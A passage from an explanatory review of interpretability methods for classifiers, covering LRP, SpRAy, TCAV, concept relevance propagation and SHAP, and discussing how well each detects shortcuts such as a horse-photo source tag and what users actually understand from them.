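The best-known result of this work comes from Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 overlapping classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that computes statistics of local image patterns and feeds them to a linear model. On horses the two had almost the same average precision, 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier. Over all the classes, the network did much better, with 72.12 per cent against 59.99.

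The LRP maps showed why the older model, the Fisher vector classifier, did so well on horses. The network's maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector maps were often brightest in the lower left corner, on a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse" instead of "car".

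The classifier's design probably made this shortcut easier to learn. The classifier computes separate statistics for eight areas, including each quarter of the picture, so its linear model can give weight to a pattern only when it appears in a particular corner. The tag is always in roughly the same place, so it also stays visible in the average map, unlike the ships' sails.

SpRAy divided the horse maps into four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, the source tag in upright photographs, and the source tag in wide photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues count these as four strategies, but it makes more sense to count three, since the two tag clusters differ only in the shape of the photograph. SpRAy separates those two because it compares maps cell by cell, and so groups them by where the relevance falls. This is a weakness, since a tag that appeared at a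 different place in every photograph might not form a cluster at all.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also call the summary free of "any human interaction". The clustering is automatic, but a person has to label the clusters, for example by looking at one and recognising that its common element is a source tag.

The neural network's aeroplane class is better evidence that SpRAy can find an unknown shortcut. The horse case doesn't show this, because the researchers already knew of the tag from looking at individual maps. They had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the edge. Photographs of aeroplanes often have plain blue sky there, so this produced smooth bands at the top and bottom. SpRAy found a cluster of maps that were bright along those bands, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by hand.

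They then filled the gaps in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while plain sky blue lowered it much less. Bands of plain colour tended to raise the score on photographs without aeroplanes. These experiments confirm that the network used the bands, although Lapuschkin and colleagues add that it did not mainly rely on them to recognise aeroplanes.

### Testing a concept that people can name

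A person still has to interpret a cluster of maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) instead starts with a concept that a person has already chosen, such as "striped". The activations of one layer of the network are a list of numbers, so each image corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per number. The paper represents the concept as a direction in that space. Unlike a pixel position, a direction can represent stripes wherever they appear in the picture.

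To find the direction, an analyst collects images of striped things and a set of random images, runs both through the network and records the activations of one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped images. For an image x and the class "zebra", the sensitivity to stripes is

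S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations, h is the zebra score as a function of those activations, and ∇h is its gradient. S(x) is positive if a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The method's summary for the whole class, called the TCAV score, is the share of zebra images with a positive S(x). If the step would raise the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9.

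Even a meaningless set of images would produce a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the GoogleNet network, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test. "Striped" was the most important concept wherever the results passed.

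The score counts only the sign of S(x), so 0.9 could mean a small or a large rise in nearly every image. A concept that raises the zebra score in half the images and lowers it in the other half gets 0.5, the value that the test treats as no relationship. The same cancellation makes B's partial-dependence curve flat in the mixed model. The score also depends on the images used to define the concept. When Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" concept, the striped pictures closest to it were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the example photographs.

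Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. Accuracy on photographs without captions indicated how much a network relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this measure.

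They then showed 50 online workers saliency maps from two of the networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers were right only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The comparison with TCAV is not entirely fair, since TCAV was given "picture" and "caption" as concepts and produced a number for each, whereas the workers had to judge their importance from four images at a time. But people who use saliency maps in practice also have to judge importance by looking at the images.

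The method can also help explain a model's errors. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network often graded these mild cases as 2. After seeing this, a doctor wanted the model to give the aneurysms less weight in mild cases. She could suggest this because someone had thought to test for aneurysms.

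### Which concepts did the network use here?

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) takes its concepts from the network itself. It treats each channel, the output of one filter in a convolutional network, as a possible concept. Its method, concept relevance propagation, works like LRP, but at a chosen layer it passes relevance through only one or a few channels.

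Suppose a bird's class score is 10, and LRP assigns 5 of it to a channel that responds to dots, 3 to one that responds to red spots and 2 to one that responds to dark eyes. The ordinary map mixes all three. Concept relevance propagation gives a separate map for each channel, with totals of 5, 3 and 2. The three maps sum to the ordinary map.

The maps still show only where each channel was relevant. To find out what a channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues search a dataset for the images in which it received the most relevance, and crop them to the relevant part. For example, the crops for channel 274 in one layer of VGG-16 showed fur in pictures of dogs. The researchers choose images by relevance rather than activation because a channel can respond strongly to an image without contributing much to the prediction.

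The main example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary map was brightest on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. This is not very informative, since the ordinary maps highlighted the head or upper body for almost every bird, whatever the species. The separate maps showed channels for red spots and black eyes at the head, two channels for dots on the body, and one for longer dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. The red-spot channel was also active on a red stripe in the tail feathers, which the ordinary map gave no reason to check.

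The method can also trace relevance from one channel to the channels below it. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel that Achtibat and colleagues call "animal on branch" got much of its relevance from channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This comes closer than a heat map to explaining how features combine. But the relevance percentages apply to one image, and they do not show what rule the network would apply if the branch were missing.

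Because a channel applies the same filter to every image, an analyst can add up its relevance over many images, much as with the SHAP values for age. The channels' names are less certain than their relevance values. Achtibat and colleagues say that "red spot" and "black eyes" reflect their subjective reading of the example images, and a channel may also respond to things those examples don't show.

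### Catalogues of internal components

Naming channels by hand is practical for one bird but not for a network with thousands of channels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a system that catalogues a model's components automatically. The system links each component to a representation of its meaning, to relevant examples in the data and to the model's predictions.

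An analyst can search the catalogue with a phrase or an image to find the components that encode a particular concept. The analyst can also compare what two models have learned, or check a model's components against the concepts that experts expect it to use. The system also rates how clear each component's meaning is, how far it responds to several unrelated things (polysemanticity), and how far it duplicates other components. The last two ratings matter because a component that responds to both fur and text has no single correct name, and removing one of five duplicates may change nothing.

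Such a catalogue solves the problem of scale and partly solves the problem of meaning. However, a list of everything a network can recognise isn't the same as its decision logic, a point Achtibat and colleagues make about global methods in general. The list does not show which of those things the network used for a particular image or how it combined them. SemanticLens does link its components to predictions, but this shows which components the network used better than it shows how the network combined them.

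A catalogue of the mixed model, 4A + 8 × |B − C|, could correctly list a component for each of A, B and C, with clear names, good examples and the average relevance of each. But unless it also included the rule that combines them, a reader would not know that B raises the output when C is no and lowers it when C is yes.

To search, an analyst also needs a hypothesis about what the model relies on. One who suspects that a medical model reads hospital labels, for example, can look for a component that responds to text. Without that suspicion, the analyst has to hope that a strange component stands out in the audit.

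### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this problem directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). A spurious cue predicts the answer in the data but has no real connection to it, like the source tag on the horses. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the scrambling tests for saliency maps.

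They trained image classifiers on three tasks: estimating the age group of a child's hand from an X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and naming ten breeds of dog. In some training sets, they added a cue to every image of one class. The cue was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class with the cue, they counted the model as spurious. They counted a model as normal only if fewer than 10 per cent switched, for every cue and every class.

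The study covered four kinds of saliency map, concept activation vectors, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. The researchers compared the maps using SSIM, as in the scrambling tests. A value of 1 means two pictures are identical. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays, where the ideal map marks only the cue.

| Maps compared with the ideal map | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
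|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, on tagged images | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, on tagged images | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Model that uses the blur, on blurred images | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture (first row), but they also marked it, only somewhat less clearly, when the model did not use it (second row). On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it does not prove that the model relies on the tag.

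The maps largely failed to mark the blur. This result is less certain than the others, because a table in the paper's appendix appears to give the same comparison for hand X-rays, with values between 0.49 and 0.92. If those values are right, the maps do mark the blurred area, although a person might still not notice that the highlighted areas have blur in common.

The maps were little help to an inspector when the images did not contain the cue, because a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. On ordinary hand X-rays, maps from spurious and normal models did look different, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. But an inspector usually has no normal version of the model to compare with.

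Concept activation vectors had a similar limitation. When the researchers tested for each cue by name, the vectors detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and they gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. Ranking the training images also helped only if the inspector started with an image that contained the cue.

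Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about the possible cues and others did not. The median ratings for models that relied on a cue were:

| Explanation | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
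| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and had concept scores rejected the faulty models. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for participants who did not know what to look for, though their figures are slightly more favourable. Without any warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores gave normal models a median rating of 4 and spurious ones 3, so the explanations did shift ratings in the right direction. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a rating that high would not stop anyone from using the model.

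*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a negative conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect an unknown cue, and argues that some may be effective. But even if explanations of spurious and normal models differ measurably, an inspector with a single model still has to recognise that something is wrong with it.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues studied the horse classifier, they found a tag that nobody had noticed in years of work with the same photographs. This seems to contradict the 2022 results, but the conditions were favourable. The tag was visible, nearly always in the same corner, and present in about one horse photograph in five, so the researchers were bound to find it if they looked at enough maps. The hardest condition for Adebayo and colleagues' methods was one in which the inspector had no images with the cue, and clustering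 would not help there either.

The aeroplane case is a stronger challenge to the pessimistic view. People who had looked at the maps one by one overlooked the smooth bands, which were as easy to miss as a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or any method that clusters maps, so their results do not rule out this kind of discovery. But SpRAy depended on the bands staying at the edges of the picture, and Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report how often a distinct cluster is harmless.

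In both the horse and the aeroplane cases, the decisive evidence came from changing the images. The researchers used the maps to decide where to look, then cut out the tag, pasted it onto a car or replaced the bands with noise. A tag can appear brightly in the maps of a model that ignores it, so an inspector who skipped this step could easily conclude that a sound model relies on the tag.

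## How much decision logic survives the summary?

A global summary replaces a model with a few numbers or curves, so different models can have the same summary. Sometimes they are very different. Compare the mixed model, 4A + 8 × |B − C|, with an additive model that has the same three yes/no features and no interaction:

output = 4A + 4B + 4C

Both models have an average output of 6, and every feature in both has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2, so their SHAP bar charts are identical. But when all three features are yes, the mixed model outputs 4 and the additive model outputs 12. The two models agree on only two of the eight possible inputs, those where B and C are both no.

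### Telling the two models apart

In both models, B has a SHAP value of +2 for half the inputs and −2 for the other half. What differs is which inputs get which value. In the additive model, B gets +2 whenever it is yes. In the mixed model, it gets +2 if C is no and −2 if C is yes. A beeswarm plot therefore separates the models: the yes dots for B all sit at +2 in the additive model and split between the two ends in the mixed one. Several other summaries also differ:

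| Summary | Mixed model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP values of A, B, C | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| SHAP value of B when B is yes | +2 or −2 | always +2 |
| Partial dependence of B | flat at 6 | rises from 4 to 8 |
| Permutation importance of A, B, C | 8, 32, 32 | 8, 8, 8 |
| SHAP interaction value of B and C | +4 or −4 | 0 |

No single kind of plot is enough in general. A model that outputs 4A + 4 and ignores B and C has the same partial-dependence curves as the mixed model, and 4A + 8B + 8C has the same permutation importances. Checking both the curves and the importances would rule out both of these models. Different models can also have the same beeswarm plot. With four features, 8 × |B − C| + 8 × |D − E| and 8 × |B − D| + 8 × |C − E| produce the same four rows of dots, and only a plot of two features together would show which ones are paired.

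Checking every pair soon becomes impractical. The mortality model has 3,081 pairs of features and 79,079 groups of three. At one minute per plot, checking the pairs would take 51 hours and checking the groups of three would take 55 days without a break. Software can pick out the strongest pairs, but the analyst's picture of the model is then incomplete again.

### Four rankings instead of one

Many developers start with the bar chart. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools, nine of whom used SHAP. All ten had ranked features by mean absolute attribution at some point. They used the ranking to check that a model relied on plausible features, to choose features for closer study and to explain the model to colleagues. Some already had doubts about this method, and one called it a "somewhat arbitrary way to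 do things".

Okeson and colleagues compared this ranking with three others, all computed from the same SHAP values:

| Statistic | Calculation | What puts a feature near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | Average size of its attributions | A large effect on average |
| Range | Largest attribution minus smallest | A large effect on at least a few people |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | A large effect on a sizeable group |
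| Frequency in the top three | Share of people for whom it has one of the three largest attributions | A larger effect than most other features, for many people |

The rankings were tested on two models. One predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census. Capital gain has a mean absolute attribution of 0.73, against 0.43 for hours worked per week, but it is among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for weekly hours. A few people with very large attributions raise capital gain's average. Capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, again because of a few extreme cases.

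The other model uses US health survey data to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both have a large range in this model, but only the white count has a large typical range. This suggests that the red count matters greatly for a few people and the white count for a larger group.

Seven of the ten developers returned for a second interview. Each looked at one of the two models in two notebooks. The first contained the usual bar chart, a beeswarm plot and a dependence plot for every feature, and the second added the other three rankings. With each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it.

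With the first notebook, most developers based their answers on the top three to five features. With the second, they became less certain. One, given four plots, was "not sure which one to trust". Five developers looked for features whose rank changed between charts and tried to find out why. One of them traced capital gain's high average to outliers. Another, after looking at the top-three ranking, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values. Three developers looked instead for features that ranked highly on every chart. This gave them more confidence in those features but reduced the four rankings to a single list again.

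The added doubt was probably healthy, since the first answers had relied heavily on one ranking. However, Okeson and colleagues did not test whether the developers' descriptions of the model became more accurate. Everyone also saw the notebooks in the same order, so a second look at the data may account for part of the change. The first notebook also included the beeswarm plots, with their information about outliers, but the developers had not used it enough to doubt the bar chart. Several developers also worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in ordinary work.

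More rankings would not distinguish the two models at the start of this section. In both, every feature has a mean absolute value of 2, a range of 4, a typical range of 4 and a place in the top three for every input. None of the four statistics uses the features' own values, so none shows that a yes for B always gets +2 in one model but sometimes −2 in the other.

### What one attribution leaves open

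People may also conclude from a single attribution that raising a feature with a positive SHAP value would raise the output, or that a feature with a value of zero has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither conclusion follows in general. The paper quotes a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

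Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

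The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question. A single training example is enough for this. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The proof is for continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

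An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone, and an applicant who earns $50,000 has a score of 60. Completeness requires the SHAP value to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the average is also 60, the SHAP value is 0, whether the score rises, falls or stays level as income changes around $50,000. A developer could change the SHAP value to +20 by lowering the scores of people who earn over $100,000 until the average fell to 40, without changing the score of anyone who earns about $50,000.

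Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under their assumptions. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. Suppose a reader uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant. Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the score rises, and sensitivity the probability when it falls, each for the least favourable model. Then

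specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A perfect test would score 2. Tossing a coin scores ½ + ½ = 1, and the reader can't be sure of doing better than that.

This is a worst case, and models trained on real data may never behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examine how often attributions mislead on average. They take one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, draw a at random from a normal distribution, and compare the attribution at x = 1 with the slope there. For a range of baselines, the two have different signs in 25 to 50 per cent of cases.

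They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. One task was to say whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output more. The other was to say whether such changes made the output vary more than in 80 per cent of comparison cases. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, as one would expect for questions about small changes. All the methods were close to chance on images, but this is weaker evidence because each question concerned a single pixel, while the SHAP software hid whole groups of pixels at a time, and few people use saliency maps to ask about one pixel.

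Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They give a formula for the chance of detecting that a feature matters, for models whose output cannot change faster than their input. Suppose the output changes by at least 0.01 somewhere within 0.05 of the current value. With n random trials, the chance of noticing is

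1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ

which is 92 per cent after five trials. For ten features that may act together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 trials. DALEX's ceteris-paribus curve applies the same idea to one feature of one row, so for the loan applicant it would be a better guide than the SHAP value.

The theorem does not apply to linear models because they behave the same way far from an input as they do near it. Someone who knows that a model is linear can calculate a feature's weight by dividing its SHAP value, computed by replacement, by the difference between the feature's value and its average. This fails when the feature is exactly at its average, because its SHAP value is then zero whatever its weight. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly notes that features near the baseline can matter greatly to the model as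 a whole and still get attributions close to zero.

### Can an additive model do the same job?

The loan model has only one feature, so it has no interactions, but a single SHAP value still doesn't show whether its score rises or falls at $50,000. Plotting SHAP values against income for a range of applicants shows the whole score curve, shifted down by the average score. More generally, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that if a model has no interactions, SHAP values computed by replacement recover the curve for every feature exactly, even when the features are correlated.

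With interactions, the curves blur. Any model can be written as its average output plus a term for each feature, each pair, each group of three, and so on. A feature's SHAP value is then

φᵢ = Σ f_S / |S|

where the sum runs over every group S that includes feature i, f_S is the group's term, and |S| is the number of features in the group. In other words, SHAP divides each joint effect equally among the features involved. If B has a SHAP value of 2, that could be an effect of its own, half of a joint effect of 4 with C, or a third of a joint effect of 6 with two other features.

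Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which separately report the joint effects of groups of up to n features. These are ordinary SHAP values when n = 1 and SHAP interaction values when n = 2. When n equals the total number of features, the explanation contains the entire model. They applied the method to a ten-feature model that predicts a person's income from the most similar people in the data. In the plot for age, the dots were scattered at n = 1 and formed a single curve at n = 10, but the explanation at n = 10 had 1,024 terms. A random forest for the same task relied on interactions among many features at once, so an explanation limited to pairs would have left out much of its logic.

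*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses SHAP's link with additive models to test whether SHAP can be trusted on a given dataset. The analyst trains an additive model on the same data, or on the original model's predictions. If the additive model easily performs as well as the original, SHAP is generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it does not, the original probably depends on interactions that SHAP values would blur. The mixed model fails this test, as it should, because its best additive approximation, 4A + 4, accounts for only a fifth of the variance in its output.

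Enouen and Liu prove that one can use SHAP to answer every question about a set of models only if none of those models has interactions between features. This is consistent with the loan example because they treat SHAP as a function over all inputs, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues consider its value at a single input. Enouen and Liu also use conditioning instead of replacement, so two correlated features that carry the same information count as interacting.

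Their results were:

| Task | Neural network | Additive model | Additive model with added interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes (normalised squared error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species on a plot of land (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, 200 classes (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird families in photographs, 37 classes (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

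A few interactions were enough to match the network on the bike and tree tasks. In the bike data, the main interaction is between the hour and whether it is a working day, because people keep different schedules at weekends. In the tree data, altitude and soil type overlap, since some soils occur only at certain altitudes. On the bird images, the additive models, which sum separate scores for patches of the image, fell far short of the network even when the patches were grouped into three-by-three blocks.

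Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a test can fail either because the original model needs interactions or because the additive model is badly trained. The first explanation is very plausible for birds, since recognising a species usually means relating its parts to one another. But the size of the gap does not precisely measure what SHAP leaves out, because poor training could account for some of it.

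A passed test shows only that the data can be predicted without interactions. The original model may still contain them. Two models can be equally accurate but wrong on different cases, so comparing predictions is better than comparing accuracy. Even identical predictions are not conclusive, because a model can contain an interaction that never affects its output on the data, as in the earlier example where B always equals A. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can make matching predictions and still get different SHAP attributions. An analyst who gets a pass could also use the additive model instead, since its curves are its actual decision logic.

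### Why do attribution methods disagree?

Analysts can also check one attribution method against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but not the same numbers.

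Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For a neural network that rated criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing rankings of the features for at least several defendants. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but some overlap was unavoidable because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three.

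For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on the unit the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored groups of neighbouring pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 3, and the feature's value is 0. Its gradient is 3, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns it 0. Both numbers are right, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in the feature, while integrated gradients measures the feature's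 contribution relative to the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises analysts to check that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and represent missing features in the same way before treating a disagreement as a fault.

The same problem occurs in global rankings. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model with 17 features. Their top-ten lists share eight features, when about six would be expected by chance. But LIME ranks home ownership first, while SHAP ranks it eleventh, and the overall agreement in order is not statistically significant. The paper warns against averaging the two rankings, because the result would reflect how the analyst scaled the numbers rather than any consensus between the methods.

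*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between methods to two main sources, how they handle interactions and how they handle features that depend on one another. The mixed model illustrates the first. At A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, SHAP divides the joint effect of B and C equally, while a break-down plot gives it all to whichever comes later in the order.

If interactions cause the disagreement, one remedy is to divide the data into regions that have none. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, do this with a decision tree that chooses its splits to reduce interactions. The best split for the mixed model is on C:

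- If C is no, the output is 4A + 8B.
- If C is yes, the output is 4A + 8 − 8B.

Both formulas are additive, so the methods would agree within each region. Together, the two formulas make up the complete rule. Nothing in the way an ordinary surrogate tree is fitted would favor splitting on C first.

Another remedy is to treat features that interact as one. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that once no interactions remain between groups, only one explanation is left, and it is the best by every measure of faithfulness they consider. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also recommends groups, after proving that scoring each feature separately fails even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features. In the mixed model, A would get 2 and the pair B and C would get 4, whatever the order. This attribution is correct but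 omits the rule that B and C must differ.

Splitting the inputs into regions preserves that rule, but the number of regions can grow quickly. If a model's output depended on whether an odd number of ten yes/no features were yes, an analyst would have to fix nine of them to remove every interaction. That would create 512 regions. Regional methods work best when a model has a few strong interactions, as the bike and tree models seem to.

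Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Even agreement between methods would not show that an explanation is correct, because methods can share a weakness and people can deliberately build models whose attributions mislead.

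### An explanation needs a question

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that explanation methods are too simple to meet the goals researchers have set for them. They view SHAP values and saliency maps as statistics. An attribution method reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers, just as an average reduces a large dataset to one number. The list's usefulness depends on whether it answers a question somebody has.

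They say that a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive idea precise and is clearly connected to that idea. A model's error rate on new data has one, because it indicates how likely the next prediction is to be wrong. So does a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to a person's input that would alter the prediction. It answers the question "What would have to be different?" for that person only.

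Bordt and colleagues argue that most attribution methods lack an interpretation. They contrast these methods with several definitions of computability that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s. Those definitions looked quite different but turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they captured one idea. Attribution methods are all supposed to measure which features are important, but they give different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

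This is a good argument against treating the methods as interchangeable, but it does not show that each of them is meaningless. Bordt and colleagues also accept that a definition can be justified by listing the properties it should have and proving that only one formula has them all. Lundberg and Lee did this for SHAP. But the properties may not be the ones that a person with a question about a model would want. Kumar and colleagues' objections to the additivity axiom give one reason for doubt, and the loan example gives another. An applicant who wants to know whether to earn more has no use for a number that changes with rich applicants' scores.

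It is best to start with a question and then choose a statistic that answers it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats two groups alike needs a fairness measure, because a zero attribution for a protected characteristic does not establish that the model is fair. Probably no statistic can answer a question as broad as "Should I trust this model?" Benchmarks cannot give a meaning to a statistic that lacks one. Statisticians don't use benchmarks to decide whether the mean is better than the median, because they know what each one measures.

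Bordt and colleagues expect most attribution methods to help mainly experts. They contrast this position with the view that a model's explanations should produce trust or general understanding, as people's explanations of their own behaviour do. They also point out that even scientists regularly misread p-values. Expertise may not be enough, since most of the developers in Okeson and colleagues' study began by describing a model through the top few bars of a chart, even though they worked with these tools regularly.

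## What do people understand after seeing these explanations?

Okeson and colleagues recorded how developers described a model after looking at its SHAP plots, but did not test whether the descriptions were right. Researchers who do test people mean different things by "understanding". They may ask participants to rate their own understanding, read information from a plot, find a fault in the data or the model, or predict the model's output for a new input.

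These can differ completely. Suppose someone has seen the SHAP bar chart for the mixed model, 4A + 8 × |B − C|. The chart has three bars, each of length 2.

| What researchers measure | A typical question | How far the chart helps |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand this model, from 1 to 7? | People can give any answer |
| Plot reading | Which feature has the longest bar? | It gives the full answer: none of them |
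| Fault-finding | Is anything wrong with the data or the model? | It gives a hint at best |
| Forward simulation | What is the output when A, B and C are all yes? | It is not enough to tell |

The answer to the last question is 4, but it would be 12 for the additive model with the same chart. Someone could therefore read the chart correctly and feel sure they understand the model, yet still have to guess its output.

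People may score well in forward simulation even if the explanation didn't help them. They already know something about the subject, such as loans or wolves, and each prediction they see can help them guess the next. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need a separate group that sees the same predictions without it. None of the three SHAP studies below had such a group.

### Looking for faults in the data

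In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They hid those problems in the Adult dataset of incomes in the 1994 US census, then watched 11 data scientists work with it.

Each participant received a printed tutorial and a notebook with the data, a trained model and a set of plots. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used an additive model, whose plots show its own calculation. After exploring the notebook, participants answered ten questions, six of which concerned one of the problems.

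| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Age set to the average, 38, for a tenth of the people with high incomes | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicated categories | Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, in two formats | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into wide bands, such as 30 to 60 | 3 of 11 |
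| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

An experienced data scientist could answer the last two questions without looking closely at any plot. The first four required participants to notice something in the data or the plots. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice the four faults and did so 11 times, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for a wish to test further. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

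The missing values are the most revealing case because the fault was visible in the plots. Filling in 38 as the age of so many high earners made the model's predictions jump at that age, which appeared as a spike in the plots for age. One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran some tests on the data, found that they agreed with SHAP about age, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But this agreement was to be expected because the model had learned from the corrupted data and SHAP described the model, so the data, the model and the SHAP plots would all have the same spike.

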